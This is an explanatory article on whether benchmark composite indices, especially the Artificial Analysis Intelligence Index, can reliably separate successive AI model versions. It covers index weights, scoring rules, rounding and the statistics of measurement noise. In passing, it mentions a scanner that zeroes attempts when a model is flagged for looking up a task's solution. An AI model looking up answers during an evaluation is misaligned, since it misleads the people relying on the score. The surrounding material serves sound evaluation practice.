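# Can benchmark indices tell successive AI model versions apart? Score differences and measurement noise

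## What an index score measures and what a gap between versions could mean

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a number from 0 to 100 that sums up how well an AI language model does on nine separate tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, computes it for new releases, and readers often judge a new version by how many points it gains. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI brought out two models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the model for a customer's hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol as an efficient one for everyday work. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI’s release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026), out the same day, compares them with older OpenAI models. Three of its results, taken at face value, are claims about progress:

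- GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 index points above GPT-6 Astra, the version it replaced (one index point is one unit on the 0 to 100 scale). That is a clear gain.
- GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points above GPT-6.1 Sol, a small gain.
- GPT-6.2 Sol, at 57, was "on par with GPT-6 Astra". That is a tie, and it matters to anyone paying the bill, because Sol cost about 15% as much per task.

The text of the report gives whole-number scores and no margin of error. Because of rounding, two scores reported as 2 points apart could differ by anywhere from just over 1 point to just under 3, and two reported as equal could differ by almost a point. The larger difficulty is that a test score is an estimate. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, describes an evaluation as an experiment with a noisy result and adds that a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is frequently within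 the noise. That remark concerns a single benchmark. An average of nine behaves differently, and how it differs depends on what goes into it.

### From one task to one number

A benchmark task is a single piece of work with a way to check the result. An early edition of Terminal-Bench, a test in which models work at a computer's command line, had tasks named "install-windows-xp" and "play-zork". A component evaluation is a set of tasks whose combined score enters the index. Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 66 tasks, is one of the nine component evaluations. Another is HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks in real open-source software projects, and its scoring is based on whether the project's maintainer would accept the model's change.

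A composite index combines a model's scores on several such evaluations into one number, here a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* calls the index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence" but says it may not apply to every use. The research organisation Epoch AI also publishes a composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which lists a lower and an upper bound beside each model's score.

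An index score is an average, so a 5-point gain can combine large gains, small ones and perhaps some losses on individual components. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own figures, that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 9 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of research tasks that is also in the index. Artificial Analysis also runs a separate Coding Agent Index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra was level with its predecessor on the same day and GPT-6.2 Sol was 3 points below its own. Most of Sol's loss came from one component, on which it fell 14 points because it more often left key facts out of its answers.

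### What sits the test

A score measures a model together with its settings and the software around it.

A model version is one release in a line of models. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded it about eleven weeks later.

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists five settings for that model, with these results on the index:

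| Effort setting | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| max | 57 | 19.2 |
| xhigh | 55 | 9.4 |
| high | 55 | 8.0 |
| medium | 52 | 6.6 |
| low | 43 | 3.1 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 52 at medium, its default setting, and 57 at its slowest setting, which is the score GPT-6.2 Sol matched. The 5-point difference between these settings is as large as the gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

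A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, runs it on a task and sets its limits. Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, Stirrup, for FrontierCode 2.0, and another, mini-swe-agent, for the two Terminal-Bench evaluations. On Terminal-Bench-Science, each command times out after 30 seconds, so a model has to run longer computations in the background, and one that handles this badly can lose credit for reasons that have little to do with science. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of 100 software engineering tasks, that the same model can score differently in different harnesses, which makes it harder to compare models.

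The last component is the grader, the program or language model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the grader is a set of automatic tests, all of which the model must pass. On HLE-Diamond, it is another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which compares the model's answer with the reference answer. Graders make mistakes too, and changing the grader can shift scores even when the models stay the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed several of its grading models in August and found that most index scores moved by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7 points.

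### Why one model gets different scores on one test

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and software then chooses one, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the software always chooses the most likely piece, and at higher values it chooses less likely pieces more often. Artificial Analysis runs reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, at 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value. Whether a model gets a given task right is then a matter of probability. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes each example as having "a certain chance of being correct or false".

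Small early differences between runs can grow on long tasks. A model that works through hundreds of commands may open a different file at the tenth step than it did in an earlier run, form a different idea of the problem and reach a different solution. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each of 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but in all five runs on only 9. Its result on the other 38 varied from run to run.

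Much of this random variation cancels out in an average over many tasks, because good luck on one task offsets bad luck on another. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic-centred language models, ran each model three times on every benchmark and changed only the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point. The exception was AA-LCR-Ar, where the scores of the three runs had an average standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.1 points.

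Testers can also average over several attempts at each task. Extra attempts by the same model under the same settings are called repeats, and they are most useful when a test has few tasks. Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics test of 30 problems ten times in autumn 2025 and a test of over 12,000 questions only once, according to *When LLMs get significantly worse*. Each of the nine evaluations in the current index uses one to five attempts per task.

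### Standard error and confidence interval

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, once each, and solves 60, for a score of 60%. Those tasks are only a sample, since the test's makers could have written a hundred others of the same kind. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of skill in language teaching, explicitly treats its 1,000 tasks as a draw from a "hypothetical super-population". We want to know what share of all such tasks the model would solve.

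The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the value it estimates. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, with a measured share *p* and *n* tasks, the formula is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. Where graders give partial credit, one divides the standard deviation of the task scores by √*n* instead.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here 60 ± 9.6, or roughly 50 to 70. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent results tend to follow, because 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. If someone repeatedly drew a fresh set of 100 tasks and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true share.

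Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. With 400 tasks and 240 solved, the score is again 60%, but the standard error falls to 2.4 points and the interval to ± 4.8.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, 2026) separates two sources of uncertainty that the calculation combines: the randomness in the model's answers and the finite set of problems on the test. If the model in the example always solved the same 60 tasks and always failed the other 40, every rerun would give 60%. The standard error would still be 4.9 points, because another hundred tasks could have contained 55 or 65 that the model can solve. If the model instead had a 60% chance of solving each task, the choice of tasks would make no difference and all the uncertainty would come from the runs. One attempt per task isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

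### Three questions about a gap

When one version scores 2 or 5 points above another, a reader may want to know any of three things.

**Would the gap appear again on a rerun?** A rerun uses the same tasks, models, settings and grader, and only the random draws differ. The resulting variation in scores is run-to-run noise. Someone who asks this wants to know whether the published difference was a fluke of the particular attempts that Artificial Analysis recorded.

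A gap between two versions can persist through any number of reruns and still depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. Suppose the old version reliably solves 60 of 100 tasks and the new one reliably solves 62. The difference is certain for those 100 tasks, but it may come from a few that the new version handles better, and another 100 tasks of the same kind might favour the old one. This task-selection noise usually matters more than variation between reruns to anyone choosing a model, because the work they need done is not in the benchmark.

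Vrdoljak and colleagues publish separate figures for reruns and for other tasks "because they answer different questions". They also test for differences between two models by comparing them task by task. All of these figures apply only to the type of work in the benchmark, and the researchers describe their leaderboard as "not a ranking of coding products or of overall model quality".

**Is the newer model more capable in general?** The answer depends on which kinds of task belong in the test, which is a separate issue from sampling. For example, in August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, in line with a rival's score of 61. GPT-6 Astra at max effort also scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GLM-5.2*. The company's first summary, which survives in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial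 Analysis benchmarks*, described "similar performance". But by 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra 6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A new version of the index that month had added two evaluations, one of long business projects and one of professional documents, and dropped a set of science questions. This change in what was tested turned a tie into a gap larger than any in the three November claims.

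The same history explains why scores are comparable only within one version of the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 points in September and 57 in November, but this drop does not mean the model got worse. For this reason, Raschka (2026) records the index version and date with every score in his public gallery of model designs. He also notes that a difference in score cannot identify its cause, which might be the training data, tool use, reasoning settings or model design. The tests are mainly English text, so they do not fully measure what a model can do in other languages or with images.

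Users may also care about things that none of the nine evaluations covers. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers of the two models ran into unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing responses, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes some of these testers missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledges that the experience of using the models could still be better.

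## How the Artificial Analysis index turns nine evaluations into one number

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average. In version 5.0.1, the edition of November 2026, Artificial Analysis expresses each result as a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

index = 100 × (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*s*₁₀)

Each *s* is a score and each *w* is its weight. The sum has ten terms because one of the nine evaluations, AA-Omniscience, supplies two scores. The weights add up to 1, so a model with perfect results would get 100. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October, the best model got 58.

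The evaluations belong to four categories, each of which counts for a quarter of the total. The methodology page of Artificial Analysis gives these details:

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 | Elo rating, from comparisons with other models' work |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Share of objectives met; zero if the model breaks a guardrail |
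| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | Meeting every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Weighted rubric score; zero if any blocking check fails |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | Passing every test |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 | Passing every test |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 | Correct answer |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 10% + 5% | 3,000 | 1 | Accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) |
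| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | Correct answer |

By early December the company's website listed a version 5.0.2, also with nine evaluations.

An evaluation's weight depends little on how many tasks it has. The four coding and science evaluations have 308 tasks in total and make up half of the index, while AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond together have 4,000 questions and make up a quarter. One physics problem in CritPt therefore moves the index as much as 75 questions in the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience.

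### From attempts to a score

Four of the evaluations (both Terminal-Benches, CritPt and HLE-Diamond) use a rule called pass@1. Each attempt counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the score is the average over all attempts:

pass@1 = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ)/*k*

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, each attempted three times, so *k* = 198. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, with 67.2%, or 133 successes. GPT-6.2 Astra is third with 64.1%, or 127 successes. The difference of six successes amounts to 0.3 index points.

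This rule doesn't measure consistency. A model that solves the same 22 of the 66 tasks in every attempt scores 33%, as does one that solves each task once in three attempts. Artificial Analysis uses a stricter rule on some tests outside the index. On VIALS-AA, for example, which tests reading scientific images, a task counts only if the model gets it right in all three attempts.

CritPt consists of research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis runs all 70 problems in the second version but counts only 40 in the index. It excludes the 30 that each of seven leading models solved in all five attempts when that version came out. Excluding them makes the gaps between scores larger. If one model solves 8 more problems than another, its score is 20 percentage points higher on a 40-problem test but only 11 points higher on a 70-problem test.

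GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, tests whether a model can answer questions about long professional documents. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each, and a language model judges each criterion separately. An attempt earns credit only if it meets all of its task's criteria, which is why Artificial Analysis calls the score "All-pass". The best model at the launch of version 5, Meta's Muse Wonder Full, met every criterion on 33% of attempts.

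All-pass scoring can turn a small improvement into a large one. Suppose a model meets each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 13 on about a third of its attempts, since 0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34. If a new version raises the 92% to 95%, the all-pass score rises to about a half, since 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51. That gain of 17 percentage points adds 0.85 points to the index. If Artificial Analysis instead used the average share of criteria met, which it also publishes, the same improvement would add only 0.15 points. Real criteria vary in difficulty and depend on one another, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

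The remaining two task-based tests give partial credit, but certain failures reduce the score to zero. In AutomationBench-AA, built by the software company Zapier, a model works across simulated versions of Gmail, Salesforce and other business applications. Each task has objectives the model must achieve and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that it must not break. A model that completes four of five objectives gets 0.8 for the task, or zero if it breaks a guardrail. In FrontierCode, an attempt gets zero if it fails a blocking check or if a scanner flags the model for looking up the solution. Otherwise it gets a weighted score across the criteria. Because of this partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5's leading score of 46% in October is not the share of its changes that a maintainer would have accepted.

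### Two scores from AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience contains 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and the model may decline to answer. A grader model labels each response correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of correct answers and makes up 10% of the index. The non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, makes up another 5%. A hallucination here is an incorrect answer the model gave when it could have declined.

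A new version can score higher on the index without answering more questions correctly if it declines to answer some that its predecessor got wrong. Its accuracy stays the same, but its non-hallucination rate rises. Cutting the hallucination rate from 50% to 30% adds one index point. A model that never gave a false answer would get all five points for non-hallucination, however few questions it could answer.

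The main figure on the test's own leaderboard is yet another one, a net score that adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for false ones and counts abstentions as zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48 in October. This score does not enter the index, and it does not mean that the model answered 48% of the questions correctly.

### The Elo rating in AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase gives models 91 tasks from four simulated business projects that run over several weeks. A model has to find the information it needs in emails, chat logs and spreadsheets, then produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation. These tasks have no single right answer, so part of the grading is comparative.

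Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes three sorts of check. Rubric checks are pass or fail, and test things such as whether the model used the correct evidence and reached the right conclusion. The other two compare its work with another model's submission for the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for the presentation. The company combines the three to catch work that looks polished but is wrong. It also found the rubric alone very demanding. Claude Fable 5 had the best pass rate at the June launch but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. An all-pass score like GDP.pdf's would have put nearly all models close to zero.

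To turn comparisons into a number, Artificial Analysis uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A rating depends on which opponents a player beats and how strong they are. On the conventional Elo scale, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R* is a rating. Equal ratings mean an even chance, a lead of 133 points means about 68%, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. Artificial Analysis looks for the set of ratings that makes the observed results most likely. It does this with a variant called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who sometimes prefer the weaker submission. The judges are three language models from different developers, and one of the three decides each comparison. The rubric results enter as synthetic matches: the company compares two models' rubric results directly and counts the outcome like any other win or loss.

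Ratings of this kind are relative, so the scale needs a fixed point. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000. It then converts a rating to the 0-to-1 scale of the index by

*s* = (Elo − 500)/2000,

and clips the result, so that anything below 500 counts as 0 and anything above 2500 counts as 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort gets 0.25, which contributes 3.75 index points. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the leader in October with 1812, gets 0.656 and 9.84 points. The range is wide compared with the differences at the top. In early December the fifteen highest entries in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ran from 1811 down to 1653, a spread worth only 1.2 index points.

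Each new model brings new comparisons, and refitting the ratings can change those of older models. To keep index scores from changing whenever a competitor releases a model, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model. The live leaderboard rating can then drift away from the frozen one, and two models added months apart have ratings based on different sets of opponents.

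### What one index point is made of

A component with a weight of *w* percent can contribute at most *w* index points. One index point therefore corresponds to 100/*w* percentage points on that component or, if it has *n* tasks of equal value, to *n*/*w* tasks:

| Component | Change worth one index point | The same in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10 percentage points | 4 of 40 |
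| Terminal-Bench-Science | 6.7 percentage points | 4.7 of 70 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10 percentage points | 6.6 of 66 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 6.7 percentage points | 8.8 of 132 |
| GDP.pdf | 20 percentage points | 20 of 100 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10 percentage points | 100 of 1,000 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 20 percentage points | 131 of 657 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10 percentage points | 300 of 3,000 |
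| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 20 percentage points | – |
| AA-Briefcase | 133 Elo points | – |

Each task in the last column represents one that the older version fails on every attempt and the newer version solves in full on every attempt. When a model attempts each task several times, smaller changes can add up to the same total. For example, 4.7 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks equal 14 additional successful attempts out of 210, which could be one extra success on each of 14 tasks.

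GPT-6.2 Sol's 2-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is thus equivalent to solving about nine more Terminal-Bench-Science tasks, or answering 600 more AA-Omniscience questions correctly, with all other results unchanged. If Artificial Analysis measured the same 9-percentage-point gain that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, that test would account for 1.35 points of Astra's 5-point lead over its predecessor on the index. The rest would have to come from the other eight evaluations.

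A model's leads on some evaluations also offset its deficits on others. At the launch of version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 4 percentage points on both FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond, and behind by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Those differences were worth +0.6, +0.4 and −0.6 index points, a net gain of 0.4 for Opus, and the final scores were 58 to 57. The totals alone make the models look nearly equal, although each was clearly ahead on at least one evaluation.

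### Rounding

Artificial Analysis calculates index scores to more decimal places than it usually shows. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, lists a score of 57.28 on an earlier version of the index. A score shown as 57 can be any score from 56.5 to just under 57.5.

Because displayed scores are rounded to whole numbers, two models shown as tied can be further apart than two models shown one point apart. For example, scores of 56.6 and 57.4 both appear as 57 although they differ by 0.8 points, while 57.4 and 57.6 appear as 57 and 58 although they differ by 0.2.

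Rounding can obscure the gap between two models. The version 5 announcement lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55, but describes Sol as "within 4 points" of Opus. The rounded scores differ by 3, so the unrounded gap could be anything from 2 to 4, and was presumably a little over 3. In November, two models were both listed at 73 on the same company's Decision Index, a separate composite for models that choose between options. Artificial Analysis (2026) nevertheless wrote that one of them, Drex Max v1.1, "narrowly leads".

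Readers who have only the whole numbers cannot make such distinctions. Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog follows new models, was impressed in August that the small model Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, "the same score" as GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind two far larger models. Because the scores were rounded, Qwen could have been almost a point above or below Luna, and anywhere from level with the larger models to nearly 2 points behind them. In September, when Artificial Analysis published version 4.3, the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 53. One decimal place might have shown a single leader, but the difference would not necessarily have been meaningful.

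### The case for and against fixed weights

Someone has to decide how much each evaluation counts. Artificial Analysis sets the weights in advance and applies the same ones to every model. (Epoch AI instead lets a statistical model work out from the data how informative each benchmark is.)

Fixed weights let anyone with the component scores recompute a total, trace a gain to the test it came from or try other weights. Raschka calculates category values for his gallery of models. In early November, his values for Mistral Large 4 were 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which average 26.05, and the official total was 26.0. Rounding and the frozen Elo ratings sometimes make the two differ more, so he copies the total directly from Artificial Analysis. Fixed weights also keep a model's score independent of which other models have taken the tests, except through AA-Briefcase.

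The weights also let the company account for factors that the scores alone don't show. If a test's questions are public, a developer can train on them, and the results will overstate what the model can do. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with held-out material in version 4.2 "to prevent gaming". In version 5, evaluations with private test sets or held-out answers make up 60% of the index.

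The drawback is that the weights rest on judgment rather than measurement. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave 34% to a category of agentic tasks and 18% to general knowledge and reasoning. By October, it gave each of the four categories, including coding, 25%. Such choices can matter when scores are close. If Artificial Analysis had dropped HLE-Diamond from version 5 and given its 10% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Opus 5.5 would have lost 0.9 points and GPT-6 Astra 0.1. Opus's printed lead was one point, but the unrounded lead could have been anywhere between 0 and 2, so a change of 0.8 might have reversed the order.

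A test's influence on the ranking depends on how much models' scores on it differ, as well as on its published weight. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science both have a weight of 15%. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 was 26 index points ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two best open-weight models. FrontierCode, on which they scored 46% and 28%, contributed 2.7 points of that lead, while Terminal-Bench-Science, on which they scored 59% and 13%, contributed 6.9.

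Scoring rules also act as hidden weights. Dividing Elo ratings by 1000 instead of 2000 would double the effect of every AA-Briefcase difference within the new range. The skills tested in different categories can also overlap. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts as coding and Terminal-Bench-Science as science, but both require the model to work at a command line in the same harness, and together they make up 25% of the index. A new version that only got better at operating a terminal could gain in both categories.

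A one-point difference in the index may therefore come from solving four more very hard physics problems, recalling 300 more facts, or answering "I don't know" more often. These are not interchangeable for someone choosing a model.

Artificial Analysis partly answers this objection itself with a family of indices for particular professions. They reuse most of the same evaluations under other fixed weights, which Artificial Analysis bases on how often each ability appears in the real tasks of a field. The weights differ a great deal:

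| Component | Intelligence Index | Legal Index | Strategy & Ops Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| AA-Omniscience, knowledge | 10% | 30% (law) | 25% (business) |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 15% | – |
| Coding and science tests | 50% | – | – |

Coding and science tests make up half of the Intelligence Index but have no weight in the other two indices. A new version that improved only on those tests could gain several points on the Intelligence Index and none on the Legal Index. Hallucinations such as invented court cases can do real damage in legal work, and a fall of 20 percentage points in the hallucination rate would add three points to the Legal Index but one to the Intelligence Index.

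## Noise on a single benchmark: rerunning the test and choosing its tasks

The usual measure of noise is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It is convenient because the variances of independent sources of noise add up to the total. The standard error is the square root of a score's variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) split the variance of a benchmark score into a part from the model's answers and a part from the choice of questions, and much of the later work builds on that split.

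### The variance of a benchmark average

Suppose a benchmark has *n* tasks and a model attempts each one *K* times. On each task the model has a solve rate *x*, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The benchmark score is the share of all attempts that succeed.

A single attempt, scored 1 or 0, has a variance of *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the model's solve rate on the task. This variance is zero for a task that the model always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 for a solve rate of one half. Let *W*, the within-task variance, be the average of *x*(1 − *x*) over the tasks. Averaging *K* independent attempts at each task divides *W* by *K*.

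The solve rates also differ from task to task. Let *B* be their variance between tasks. This variance causes task-selection noise, so more attempts at the same tasks do not reduce that noise.

One task's share of successes therefore has variance *B* + *W*/*K*, and averaging over *n* independently chosen tasks divides this by *n*:

Var(score) = (*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*

For tasks scored 0 or 1, *B* is the average of *x*² minus *p*², and *W* is *p* minus the average of *x*², where *p* is the average solve rate. They add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so with one attempt per task the formula reduces to the usual *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A score of 60% fixes the sum at 0.24 but not how it divides between *B* and *W*. The sum is all *B* if the model always solves the same tasks, and all *W* if it has a 60% chance of solving each task.

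Take a benchmark with 70 tasks and three attempts at each, the size of Terminal-Bench-Science, and a model that solves 60%. Suppose the 0.24 splits evenly, so that *B* = *W* = 0.12. The variance is (0.12 + 0.04)/70 ≈ 0.0023, and the standard error is 4.8 percentage points. Other numbers of attempts give these standard errors, in points:

| Attempts per task | Same tasks again (*W* only) | Other tasks of the same kind (*B* and *W*) |
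|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| no limit | 0 | 4.1 |

Increasing the attempts per task from three to ten requires 490 more attempts and lowers the figure in the last column by about half a point. Adding 70 new tasks with three attempts each requires only 210 more attempts and lowers the figure to 3.4.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the same formula and also conclude that a tester with a fixed number of attempts should cover as many tasks as possible, and repeat tasks only after running out of new ones. They measured the split by running models up to 64 times per question on two tests, GAIA (multi-step questions that need tools) and FRAMES (questions whose answers lie across several documents). *B* made up between 30% and 77% of the total variance. The lowest share came from GPT-4o on the hardest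 GAIA questions, of which it solved under 7%. The even split in the example is therefore within the range for real models, though none of those models is recent. Zhou, who studied single-turn coding problems, recommends estimating the split from a pilot with two or three runs, then using the rest of the budget to cover more problems.

### A rerun or a new set of tasks

Only *W*/(*nK*) contributes to the noise when the same tasks are rerun, but both terms contribute when the score is generalized to other tasks of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the same tasks "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across tasks of that kind "generalized accuracy". NIST analysed 22 models and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

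A common mistake is to pool the runs, treating 70 tasks with three attempts each as 210 separate tasks. In the example, this gives a standard error of √(0.24/210), or 3.4 points, which is too large for a rerun (2.4) and too small for new tasks (4.8). The error can be larger in practice. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a finding by Zhou that pooled intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been for the same coding problems and about half as wide as they should have been for new ones.

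On the 100 software tasks of Vrdoljak and colleagues, with five runs each, the 95% intervals for rerunning the test were ±0.4 to ±1.9 points, depending on the model. The intervals for the choice of tasks were two to ten times as wide, at ±3.3 to ±5.5 points.

But nobody drew these tasks at random. People wrote them, reviewers selected some, and every model takes the same list. One can therefore argue that *B* is not noise. Ye argues that a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so the spread of their solve rates is not sampling noise. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, likewise treat a benchmark as a finite population of questions. On that view, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty once a model has answered all of them.

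Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts this view when the goal is to answer the listed questions themselves, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a set of important open problems. On most benchmarks, though, people care about the underlying ability. Wang gives the example of one model that reliably gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another that gets 52, and calculates that the choice of questions alone typically moves such a count by 5. Ye agrees that the underlying ability is the right target when the problems represent a larger population of tasks.

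That reply is right in substance, but the formula is only approximate because it assumes that tasks are drawn at random. The true uncertainty is somewhat smaller than the formula gives when test makers balance tasks across subjects, and larger when they take many tasks from a few sources.

### How far agent scores move between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, made the largest measurement of run-to-run noise on agent tasks, with 60,000 attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. They tested three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the full set.

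The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% in one harness, with single runs from 28.8% to 32.4%. The standard deviation of a single run was 0.7 to 1.8 points across the twelve combinations, with a median of 1.5. The formula gives nearly the same number, √(0.12/500) = 1.5 points, for *W* = 0.12 and 500 tasks.

Setting the temperature to zero did not help. In theory the model should then give the same answer every time, but rounding in parallel computation still changes an occasional word. On one task, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens (word fragments). Then one run searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second solved the task. DeepSWE-preview's average also fell by 11 points at temperature zero. Miller had advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because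 it can turn *W* into *B*. If solve rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. If the model always gives its likelier answer, every solve rate becomes 0 or 1, so *W* vanishes but *B* triples to 1/4. Repeated runs could have reduced *W*, but they cannot reduce *B*.

These three models are well behind the current frontier, but newer models' scores don't always vary less between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can make programs run faster, reports standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.4 points between independent runs for GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview. In *EvoWeb* (2026), where agents build and revise 32 web applications, Claude Fable 5 varied by only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each varied by about 2.5. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 finished 0.1 points apart, a gap the paper attributes to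 noise.

Both papers used three runs, which makes their standard deviations very rough. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval extends from about half to six times the measured value. Wang gets a much more precise estimate from the same data by computing the variance within each task, averaging over all tasks and dividing by *n*. In a simulation with 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, the usual method of comparing the five total scores gave an estimate with 500 times the variance of Wang's.

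The variance of the measured success rates overestimates *B* by about *W*/*K* because it includes luck on each task, so one has to subtract that amount. Wang found that skipping a correction of this kind on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, led to errors of about 70% in the between-task part of a comparison, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### Two models on the same tasks

To compare two models, take the difference between their shares of success on each task and average these differences. If both models attempt each task *K* times, the variance of the result is

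Var(difference) = (*B*₁ + *B*₂ − 2*C* + (*W*₁ + *W*₂)/*K*)/*n*

Here *C* is the covariance of the two models' solve rates, which is positive when tasks that are easy for one model tend to be easy for the other. It equals *r*√(*B*₁*B*₂), where *r* is the correlation between the solve rates. The formula subtracts *C* because if a benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the gap between them changes little. The two models' luck on individual attempts is independent, so nothing cancels in *W*.

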